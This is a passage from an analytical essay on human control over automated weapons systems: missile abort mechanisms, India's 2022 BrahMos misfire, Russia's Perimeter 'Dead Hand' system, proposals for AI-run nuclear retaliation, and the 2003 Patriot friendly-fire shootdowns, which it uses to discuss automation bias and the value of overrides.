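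Frankel saw an advantage in those minutes. An enemy might doubt that a president would launch irrecallable missiles on a few minutes' warning, but find it easier to believe that he would launch missiles he could still destroy. Frankel also mentioned the objection that leaders might use the abort to "play chicken" with nuclear weapons, but considered it unrealistic in light of the previous 40 years. Leaders in those years had no abort, so their caution is weak evidence of what they would have done with one.

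The idea has come back several times. Cole (2001) reports in *Strategic Weapons* that former senator Sam Nunn wanted the United States, Russia and other countries to fit their missiles with self-destruct devices. Nunn thought the devices would protect against accidental launches better than missile defence would, and cost less. Allen and Levin argue that modern encryption has made the old fear of sabotage obsolete, and want the Pentagon to build an abort mechanism into Sentinel, the missile that will replace Minuteman.

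The United States has not adopted any of these proposals. A 1971 agreement with the Soviet Union obliges each side to make every effort to render harmless a weapon launched by accident, but Frankel found no device for doing so and no official study of one. Since 1994 the United States has kept its missiles aimed at the open ocean in peacetime. This should make a technical accident less deadly, but it would not help after a false warning, because the crews would select real targets before launching.

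### What an abort is worth

An abort reduces the harm from mistaken launches but may tempt an enemy to attack. A government should keep it if

f × a × L > q × d × D.

On the left, f is the yearly chance of a mistaken launch, a is the share of such launches that the abort would stop, and L is the loss from one it doesn't stop. On the right, q is the yearly chance of a serious crisis, d is the added chance that an enemy attacks in that crisis hoping to exploit the abort, and D is the damage from that attack.

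Suppose f is 0.002, a is 0.8 and L is 100, while q is 0.05, d is 0.02 and D is 100. These figures are invented. The left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.10, so the abort is worth having. The two sides are equal when d is 0.032, so the government should give up the abort if it would lead an enemy to attack in more than about one crisis in 31.

L could be smaller than D, because a single missile launched by accident might do less damage than an enemy's planned attack. If L were 50, the left side would fall to 0.08 and the abort would no longer be worth having.

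The formula also assumes that leaders behave the same way with an abort as without one. In the example, mistaken launches cause an average loss of 0.20 a year without the abort. With it, the average loss is 0.14, made up of 0.04 from mistaken launches and 0.10 from the added attacks. If leaders launched more readily because they expected to be able to abort, and f rose to 0.005, the total would return to 0.20. Frankel's "chicken" objection therefore matters even if nobody steals a code.

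Nobody knows the true values of f and d. The United States put its first intercontinental missile on alert in 1959 and has never launched one at an enemy by mistake. With f at 0.002, the chance of such a record over 67 years would be 87 per cent. With f at 0.01, it would still be about half.

The attacker in the earlier example, who stood to gain 40 and lose 100, needed about a 58 per cent chance of disabling the retaliation before it made sense to strike. Vaguely hoping that he had stolen some codes would not be enough, particularly if submarines carried missiles with different codes. This favours the abort, provided he does not overestimate what his spies have stolen.

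### India's accidental launch in 2022

On 9 March 2022 India fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, for reasons unrelated to any false warning. DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) quotes the first explanation, a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August an inquiry blamed three officers for departing from standard procedures. Kadidal (2022) reported for the defence publisher Janes that the air force dismissed them.

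The details came out because one of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in court. The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan* reports that the air force told the judges a convoy was about to move as part of an inspection while the missiles' combat connectors were still attached to a junction box on the launcher. The air force said the convoy commander had failed to make sure they were disconnected. The inquiry heard 16 witnesses, and Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* reports that it held three members of the combat team responsible. Sharma maintains that the air force blamed him unfairly.

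Whoever was at fault, unplugging the missiles before moving them would have been the simplest protection. It would not have weakened deterrence, since a crew can plug them in again when it needs to fire.

By the Pakistani air force's figures, the missile reached the border 182 seconds after launch, so an abort would have had to work quickly. The people beside the launcher could see at once that it had fired, and unlike the officers in 1979, they did not have to work out whether an attack was real. But under Frankel's rules, which he intended for nuclear missiles that fly for half an hour, only someone with the authority to launch could order the destruction. Calling a senior commander from a launcher in northern India might have taken the full three minutes. India could let a local officer destroy conventional missiles, but more people would then know the codes.

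That risk may be acceptable for a conventional missile. An enemy who stole the codes could disable one type of weapon but would still face India's nuclear forces, so D is fairly small. L may not be small, because the other side can mistake a conventional missile for the start of something worse. When India's government defended the dismissals, it conceded that the accident could have led to a warlike situation, as The Wire reports in *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. With f at 0.02, a at 0.5 and L at 5, the left side is 0.05. With q and d as before and D at 10, the right side is 0.01.

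India's official explanation came two days after the launch, and some Pakistani analysts still reject it. Ul Hassan (2024), in *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*, doubts that the launch was an accident, and Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani research institute, considers deliberate targeting the most likely explanation. A deliberate test of Pakistan's defences and a careless crew's mistake would look the same on Pakistani radar. If the missile had self-destructed before reaching the border, Pakistan would have had some evidence that India did not want it to arrive.

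Pakistan did not fire back. The missile was in its airspace for less than four minutes, and a policy of launching before impact would have forced Pakistan to decide within that time whether India was attacking. Because Pakistan waited, it could see that the missile had hit a wall.

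## The Soviet and Russian Perimeter system

Soviet planners also wanted to wait for proof of an attack before retaliating, but by then American missiles might have killed everyone with the authority to give the order. Perimeter, which entered service in January 1985, could transmit a launch order to the surviving missiles even after the leaders were dead and the telephone lines cut.

Westerners usually call Perimeter "Dead Hand", a name that suggests a machine firing by itself. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Pavel Podvig (2026), a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, uses "Dead Hand" for a general approach to command in which a reserve command post can order retaliation once it has lost contact with the leadership. He uses "Perimeter" for one of several communication systems that would deliver the order.

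The approach dates from a dispute among Soviet missile designers in the late 1960s, which a government commission settled by recommending that the country absorb an attack and then retaliate. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives two reasons why launch on warning was not the main plan. American missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet silos, and the Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to detect them early. According to one Soviet document, the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The surviving launchers could retaliate only if an order reached them.

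### From the leaders' signal to the command rockets

Outsiders know little about the system for certain. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book that Podvig edited in 2001, relies on a few unclassified publications, mainly by Bruce Blair and Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command. In *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, the exiled Kremlin critic Mikhail Khodorkovsky (2026) writes that Yarynich was also Blair's source. If so, much of what both men published is based on Yarynich's testimony.

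By these accounts, the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order in peacetime. When the early-warning system reports an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff sets up a conference call, probably between the head of state, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command", which connects the command links and gives at least one reserve post conditional permission to order a launch. Leaders can also send it during a crisis, before any alarm. It launches nothing by itself, so Podvig thinks the threshold for sending it is not prohibitively high.

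Sensors must then detect nuclear explosions on the country's territory, apparently from seismic shocks and other effects. Gennady Khromov, who had worked for the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission since the 1960s, insisted on this condition in handwritten notes. Podvig published a translation of them on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019). If the leaders are still alive, they decide whether to retaliate. Podvig, drawing on an interview with Khromov, writes that they might not have responded to a single missile or even a single explosion, presumably because they would have thought it was an accident.

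If the reserve post cannot reach the leaders or the General Staff, authority passes to its crew. Yarynich told *Wired* in 2009 that the system would first check for a working line to the General Staff. If it found one, and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, it would shut down, since officials were presumably alive to give orders. The journalist David Hoffman describes the crew as three duty officers in a spherical bunker deep underground.

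The crew can then launch the command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order with its codes. When missiles in silos receive the order, they launch without any action by their own crews. The command rockets are the best-documented part of the system. *Judgement Day*, from the Bulgarian site Actualno, explains that engineers flew seven test rockets between 1979 and 1986, and that data Russia and the United States later exchanged under arms treaties revealed that a regiment kept the rockets near the village of Yurya.

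| Step | Who could stop the sequence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The leaders send the preliminary command | The leaders, by not sending it | Yarynich's writings, Podvig's reconstruction |
| Sensors detect nuclear explosions | The leaders, if they survive | Khromov's notes and interview |
| The reserve post loses contact | Anyone who restores the line in time | Yarynich's testimony, partly inference |
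| The bunker crew takes over | The crew, by not launching the rockets | Yarynich's testimony; their written orders are secret |
| The rockets broadcast the order | For silo missiles, nobody, as far as is publicly known | Treaty data for the rockets, testimony for the automatic launch |

The evidence therefore suggests that a human made the last decision in the Soviet system. Once the command rockets began to broadcast, the launch of the missiles in silos could no longer be stopped. Submarine and bomber crews would still have had to carry out the order themselves. It is unclear whether the leaders could withdraw a preliminary command after sending it.

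It is also unclear how free the bunker crew would have been to refuse to launch. An officer with strict orders to launch once every condition is met may have almost as little discretion as an automated system.

### The automatic versions

Soviet designers considered at least two ways for Perimeter to work without the crew. The original plan used a timer. The leader would activate the system at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch unless he sent a stop order within a set period. He could send the order if he learned that the warning was false, but not if he was dead or his telephone had failed. According to the 2001 chapter, the officials who approved Perimeter took into account that they might be unable to stop the process once it was running, and they rejected the automatic mode as potentially dangerous.

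The other proposal appears in an internal Communist Party document from 1985, which Podvig published on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006). Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for the arms industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to the idea of a fully automated retaliatory system. The top command would switch it on in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". The system would have been much closer to Kahn's machine than Perimeter was, though the command would have left it off in normal times.

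*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, contains interviews collected after the Cold War in which former officials disagree about whether the system was fully automatic. General Varfolomey Korobushin of the missile forces described a system that leaders would activate only in a crisis, and that would then launch every missile automatically when sensors detected light, radioactivity and pressure. Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee adviser, agreed that a system was working by the early 1980s but said it was not completely automatic. Viktor Surikov, who helped to run a missile research institute, said that Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev had rejected the automatic design on Korobushin's advice.

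Belyakov's memorandum is stronger evidence than these recollections because he wrote it at the time, for readers who could have corrected him. He would have had no reason to complain in 1985 if the automatic system had already existed. General Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff told Hines and colleagues that the system was rejected because such triggers were too dangerous, and because better early warning and faster missiles had made them unnecessary. The danger is a plausible reason, but the claim about early warning is harder to reconcile with Podvig's research, which describes a warning system so unreliable that its operators distrusted it.

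### Time to wait

Yarynich saw Perimeter as a safeguard against hasty decisions. Without it, a leader who gets an ambiguous warning must either launch at once or risk dying before he can. With Perimeter, he can send the preliminary command and wait, knowing that his death will not prevent retaliation.

Suppose a leader counts the loss from starting a war by mistake as 100 and the loss from letting a real attack go unanswered as 20 (the figures are invented). Without Perimeter, he should launch at once if he is more than 83 per cent sure the warning is real (100/120). If Perimeter has a 90 per cent chance of retaliating without him, the expected loss from waiting during a real attack falls from 20 to 2, so he should launch at once only if he is more than 98 per cent sure (100/102).

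This makes the best-known false alarms look less dangerous. If Khromov was right, Soviet leaders would not have launched missiles in 1983 in response to the satellite warning that Petrov dismissed, and the worst outcome that night would probably have been a preliminary command. Perimeter was not yet in service, but the practice of waiting for explosions before launching was already in place. Podvig also doubts that President Yeltsin used his briefcase during the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995. Some evidence suggests that officers demonstrated it to him the following day.

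Podvig describes two other alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a radar unit in the Far East ran the computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how it worked, without telling his superiors. Command posts up to the General Staff received word of a missile attack from China, and officers called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 the warning system processed the path of an American missile used for calibration as if it were real. No one started the launch procedure in either case.

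### Mistakes while the system is active

But a leader who can wait safely may also send the preliminary command more readily, and each time he does, he removes a safeguard. The remaining conditions are nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, and a single warhead on Moscow could satisfy both. An unauthorised launch by one American submarine might kill the leaders who, according to Khromov, could have chosen to overlook a single explosion. The bunker crew would then have to make that decision with less information than the leaders would have had.

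The crew would also have to know whom to retaliate against. Ground sensors can detect an explosion without identifying who caused it. The crew might have early-warning data from before communications failed, which would usually show where the missiles came from. In January 1978, however, such data falsely indicated a Chinese attack.

The risk of an accidental launch therefore depends heavily on how long the system stays active. If leaders activate it only after an alarm, it might be active for half an hour. Under Belyakov's proposal it would have been active for the whole crisis. In a two-week crisis, faulty sensors and broken cables would have had 672 times as long to coincide, with no crew to notice. Khromov told Podvig that the designers of the wider command system wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Leaving a machine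 active during every crisis would have made that standard much harder to meet.

Perimeter encourages Russia's leaders to wait before retaliating only if they still plan to wait. Under its 2020 nuclear doctrine, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data about a ballistic missile attack, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other "air and space attack means". Podvig takes this to mean that launch on warning is possible but not preferred. Russia has better satellites and radars, but the submarines that might attack it are no farther away, and he sees no reason to think that the basic procedure has changed. This is an inference, because nobody outside the Russian command knows how its leaders would react to a warning today.

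### A deterrent the enemy had not heard of

An attacker who has never heard of a system does not count it when he estimates the chance of retaliation. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union did not try to explain to the United States how its command procedures guarded against decapitation. An American planner who hoped that killing the Politburo would prevent retaliation therefore had no more reason to give up that hope in 1985 than in 1984.

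Even while secret, the system could have retaliated for Moscow after deterrence failed. It could also have steadied the Soviet leaders, and the calculation above depends only on their knowing about it, which they did. If Perimeter's purpose was to let the leaders wait, telling the Americans was unnecessary and might have helped them find the bunkers and jam the signals. Belyakov wanted his automatic system for deterrence, so he needed the notification.

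Disclosure might not have worked anyway. When the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, American officials were sceptical. They could have dismissed an announcement about an automatic system as a bluff, especially during a crisis.

Blair made Perimeter public in 1993. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* called it an open secret from then on, but in 2009 a KPBS radio host thought few people had known about it until recently. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was in operation. In 2025 former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Trump, who replied that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

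An attacker today knows that the system exists but not how much of it is automatic, and a government that wants to deter him may prefer not to clarify this. *Russia Has Modernised the Perimeter Nuclear Retaliation System* (Yesina, 2026), a report for the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, describes the most alarming version, in which artificial intelligence software decides whether to launch the command rockets and can act without an order from the defence ministry. It also describes a timer mode that closely resembles the plan which, according to the 2001 chapter, Soviet officials rejected. The report cites no document for either claim and appears to get Yarynich's name wrong, so it is poor evidence of how the system works, though it does show what the state press is content for readers to believe.

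### New construction under Kosvinsky Kamen

In September 2026 the Sunday Times and two investigative groups, Denmark's Danwatch and Russia's Dossier Center, published findings on a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals. The Russian military calls the post Object 1335. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) draws on more than two million procurement documents that the reporters collected from a public database. Between 2018 and 2024 the military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site.

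According to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026), the papers also mention at least 24 underground chambers, and the main exit is about 2.5 kilometres from the emergency exit. Purchases, which peaked in 2020 and 2021, included earthquake-resistant air conditioning and filters against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination.

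These records are good evidence of a large, expensive and well-protected bunker, but much weaker evidence of what the equipment inside does. For that, the investigators relied on articles by retired officers. Major General Viktor Khalin, who helped develop Perimeter, wrote in 2022 that its automation system was going on trial duty at Object 1335. Colonel Yuri Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the site had gone on full combat duty in 2023. The Ukrainian news service TSN adds in *Putin's Dead Hand* that a secret 2005 decree ordered a new control element for the system, that Khalin led the work, and that the element had passed its tests by 2010.

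Khalin claims that Russia can now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. According to Khodorkovsky, a person makes the final decision in the automated mode. In the automatic mode, once the leadership has activated the system and the programmed conditions hold, it can launch without another human decision. A surviving leader might still be able to stop it, but an officer in the bunker would no longer have to agree to the launch.

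Khalin is well placed to know, but he is describing his own work in a newspaper for missile veterans. He writes about what the equipment can do, and does not say that Russia's leaders have ever selected the automatic mode or plan to. A government might want that option for the worst case and still leave the crew in charge.

The visibility of the construction looks more like carelessness than a signal to the West, although Inshe TV's *What Is Putin's "Dead Hand"* (2026) reports that some military analysts think the Kremlin left the tenders and building work visible on purpose. The Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access to the procurement database, and Danwatch's reporters needed special scripts and servers in three countries to copy it. President Putin had also told his commanders in November 2020 about work on an extremely well-protected command post, and the Kremlin made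 his remarks public, which would have been a simpler way to send a signal.

The reasons for the work are also uncertain. Yesina quotes Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence lecturer, who connects it with the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. But the United States first used those bombs there in 2025, after most of the recorded purchases, so they cannot explain why building sped up in 2018. Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist quoted in the same article, cites broader Russian worries about growing American capabilities, which fits the dates better.

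### Podvig's reply

Podvig answered within days that Russia could not have reactivated the Dead Hand because it had never switched it off. According to a history of the unit at Object 1335, on a poster that the Dossier Center found, the first proposals date to the late 1970s, construction began in 1982, and work has continued to the present. Podvig accepts that Russia has made a major upgrade but sees nothing to suggest that the principles of command have changed. He argues that any country that plans to retaliate needs a command post that can survive an attack, so building one is not a sign of paranoia.

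The poster supports him on whether the system ever stopped working. His answer to Khalin is less conclusive. He writes that the automatic mode is not entirely new, because the capability existed in the 1980s. But the chapter in his own book concludes that the Soviet Union never deployed Perimeter in a configuration that let the command rockets launch automatically, and in 2006 he told a reader that Perimeter "did not and does not" have an automatic response. These statements are compatible if the earlier two are about the rockets, which wait for an order, and the later one is about the command post that sends it. Otherwise, Khalin may be describing something new.

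Podvig also doubts that, if the rule is to launch when certain conditions hold, it matters much whether an officer turns a key on seeing a red light or a wire carries the signal to the lock. He worries more about automation at an earlier stage, when computers assess the warning data and leaders decide whether to send the preliminary command.

One of his own examples weakens this argument. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to raise readiness to about 30 Soviet command centres. Only one obeyed, while the others recognised the order as a mistake. Automatic equipment would have carried out the order at all 30. The comparison is imperfect, because those officers could see that the world was at peace and only had to ignore an order to go on alert. The bunker crew would have sensors indicating nuclear explosions and no contact with Moscow. Doubt would then be harder to justify and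 usually wrong, though it would be right in a case such as the single stray warhead on Moscow, where the sensor readings and the loss of contact are real but the country is not under general attack.

### An American dead hand

In 2019 two American specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed a US counterpart to Perimeter in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, an article for War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. They concluded that the United States might need an artificial intelligence system to detect the attack and direct US forces according to decisions made in advance.

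The proposal shares Perimeter's nickname but would automate a different part of the process. Perimeter gives leaders more time by letting them wait for explosions. Lowther and McGiffin wanted a system that could act faster than leaders, so a machine would make the assessment that Podvig least wants to automate.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's centre for artificial intelligence, rejected the idea soon afterwards. He strongly supported using AI in the armed forces but made an exception for nuclear command.

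The strategic objection is that the United States already has hidden missile submarines, so if an attack killed the president, a successor would have time to decide how to respond. Lowther and McGiffin could reply that the successor also has to survive and be able to contact the submarines, but better communications and a secure line of succession would address that weakness without letting a machine decide. During the Cold War the United States had command rockets of its own, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which could broadcast a launch order once people had given it.

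There is also a technical objection. A program that learns to recognise nuclear attacks needs examples, and there has never been a missile attack on the United States, so engineers would have to train it largely on simulations. Such a program would very probably have taken the false alarm of November 1979 for a genuine attack, because that alarm came from simulated data. After 1979, engineers would think to program a machine to check the satellites and radars, as the officers on duty did, but they would have more trouble listing the checks that nobody has needed yet.

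## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and an override that was not used

In the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American air-defence crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado bomber. The crew had about one minute to decide and very little to consult, whereas the officers who exposed the false alarm of November 1979 had several minutes and other sensors.

The crew operated a Patriot battery, which consists of missile launchers, a radar and a control station where soldiers watch the radar picture. Hawley (2017), who worked on the system for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort the missile in flight. Engineers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system designed to defend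 against nuclear missile attack at the edge of space, but Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly.

### About one minute

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, describes what followed. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar picked up the aircraft, which had just begun its descent. Patriot's computer compares each object's flight path with stored criteria. The Tornado's descent matched those for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and the screen showed one coming straight at the battery. Patriot then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer.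 The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed, and the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing both men aboard.

The inquiry's summary gives a duration for only one part of this sequence, the minute or so the crew had to decide. According to the summary, the crew launched the missile, but Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode, in which the missile would have launched unless the soldiers intervened. In either case, they could have prevented the launch. Delaying it would probably have been enough, because the inquiry thought the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

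But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They also believed that the missile was aimed at them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence, disciplined nobody and blamed a failure in the aircraft's IFF equipment. The British inquiry named several other contributory factors. The table shows the main ones, with a judgement of what correcting each would have done.

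| Factor | What the British inquiry found | Likely effect of correcting it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have | Tighter criteria might have excluded the Tornado |
| The aircraft's IFF | It had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not show | A correct encrypted reply would have prevented the shootdown |
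| The battery's IFF | It could send the encrypted query, but lacked the codes for a simpler one | Little, if the aircraft's equipment had no power |
| Communications | The battery's own equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a neighbour's radio link | The crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
| Training and firing doctrine | Crews learned to fire early and had little practice with false alarms | A crew that waited would probably have seen the symbol change |

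Some of these problems were old. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, wrote that the encrypted IFF system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", because air-defence systems did not share their radar pictures in the way people assumed they did. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, traces the trouble to Patriot's development by the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, in which operators tested the system only when it was too late to change the basic design. Testers had already seen that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it.

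### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without properly weighing it against other evidence. Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air-defence branch, suspected something like it after the war. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, quotes his worry about "unwarranted trust in automation". Vane also saw how hard it was to stay alert in a job he described to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

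The Tornado shootdown is a less clear example of this bias than it first appears, because the crew's screens showed no evidence that the computer was wrong. A soldier with no special faith in machines might well have fired too, given the same symbol, rules and silence from the aircraft. The misplaced trust was mostly in the training. The Army admitted in a briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the sky.

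Measuring automation bias requires comparing what people decide with a machine's advice and what they decide from the same evidence without it. Experiments allow this comparison, but accidents don't. In a 2024 study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves, and whether the aid was described as highly competent.

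The participants were members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong, so the study cannot show how often a Patriot crew would defer to its computer. But it suggests that brief training may be worse than it looks if operators learn enough to rely on a system but not to know when it fails.

### What changed in ten days

Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar or other equipment without hurting anyone. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

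By then, Army commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired, so they now had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computer stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

But the radars were still showing missiles that did not exist. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) describes seeing such false tracks before the invasion, when he was a television reporter travelling with a Patriot battalion. A battery in Jordan had already had the same problem, but the Army had not told units in Kuwait. White's father said the only warning his son's squadron received was the news about the Tornado.

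Shortly after midnight, one battery reported an incoming missile to a command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front detected what seemed to be the same missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these reports made the soldiers at all three posts increasingly confident. However, *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could create the false track of a ballistic missile between them. The agreement between the batteries may therefore have been part of the fault rather than independent confirmation.

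The officer in charge at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says that the officer only wanted to prepare to fire, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, it fired. In its summary, as reported by the Post, Central Command says only that the command centre ordered the launch, but Riggs's unnamed Army sources support Hawley's account. They add that an operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone had checked.

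It is unclear what the battery fired at. Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile. Hawley thinks they fired at a missile that did not exist, and that the interceptor's seeker then found the aircraft. The disagreement is hard to settle because the battalion's data recorders were broken.

The standby rule gave officers an extra decision without making clear what they were deciding. An order that sounded like preparation actually triggered firing. Semi-automatic mode would have kept preparing and firing separate, but Hawley considers it too slow for use against ballistic missiles.

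### Having an override and using it

After the launch, someone could still have aborted the missile. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command centre for not aborting it, saying he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight. The officer would have had to realise that his order had fired a missile, doubt a report that two batteries had confirmed, and act on that doubt before the missile arrived. Central Command decided against disciplining anyone.

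An override can therefore be documented, work as designed and be available in time, and still make no difference. The operator also needs a reason to doubt the system and permission to act on that doubt.

Patriot crews held their fire in two other cases. According to Riggs's sources, a battery about 100 miles to the south saw a second F/A-18 change to a missile on its screens that night. It had orders to launch, but its officers were farther back and had more time, and they waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw 15 missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and was allowed to fire on its own authority, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and did not fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

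*Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much, because Patriot gave them so little time and information. That may be right about the Tornado, but it is less convincing for the battery to the south, whose officers used the extra time to look at data that Patriot already provided.

Extra time doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it, though. In December 2024 an American cruiser shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us." The investigation found that the officer supervising the battle gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute.

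A military could test an override by measuring how often crews use it correctly. As an invented example, if a system would wrongly engage one friendly aircraft in 10,000 without intervention, operators who stop one mistake in ten reduce the rate only to 0.9 in 10,000, while operators who stop nine in ten reduce it to 0.1. Such a test requires realistic mistakes to practise on, but Raytheon's trainer in Kuwait told soldiers that he could not get Patriot to reproduce the false tracks. Hawley concludes that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automatic.

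### Would more intervention let real missiles through?

Operators who stop the system more often will sometimes stop it from engaging a real missile. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine caused damage. One missile that gets through can kill many more people than the two shootdowns, which killed three. In 1991 a Scud missile that Patriot failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Saudi Arabia.

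Suppose extra checks had prevented both shootdowns, saving three lives, and every missed missile would have killed 28 people. Counting lives alone, the checks would have been worth having only if they raised the chance of missing each of the nine missiles by less than about 1.2 percentage points (3/(9 × 28) ≈ 0.012). If a missed missile killed three people on average, because many would land on empty ground, the limit would be about 11 points. The objection is therefore a serious one against checks that slow the response to a ballistic missile.

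That argument has much less force in the Tornado's case. Patriot batteries fired in 11 engagements during the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two that hit friendly aircraft. None was against a real anti-radiation missile. Crews who had waited before firing at every supposed anti-radiation missile would still have engaged all nine ballistic missiles. Waiting would have risked their own lives, because such a missile might have been real, but the inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected what Iraq was known to have.

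Some checks also take little time. An operator who looks up an object's speed gains new information without having to become more reluctant to fire at everything. The value of such a check depends on how many alarms are false. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the war, so mistaking one flight in about 4,600 for a missile would have produced as many false alarms as there were real missiles. Riggs reports hundreds of false tracks. If there were 200, fewer than one missile track in 20 was real. If Iraq had instead fired 200 missiles, half the tracks would have been real, and the crews would have had far less time to check each one.

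The Defense Science Board similarly wrote that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. It called for more operator control. Hawley agrees that crews trusted the system too much, but warns that operators who trust it too little could be overwhelmed in a mass attack.

Uncorrected mistakes can weaken a defence too. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that there is often no time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of action. Iraq happened not to fire any more ballistic missiles.

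The Army later taught crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications, but did not lengthen their training much. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

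## Experiments on whether automated threats are believed and obeyed

The Patriot shootdowns show how soldiers treat their own automated system, but not how an enemy would react to one. As far as is known, no government has had to decide in a crisis whether to defy a nuclear launch system it knew was automatic and switched on. Researchers have therefore asked survey participants to make that decision, and have studied similar decisions in simulated crises.

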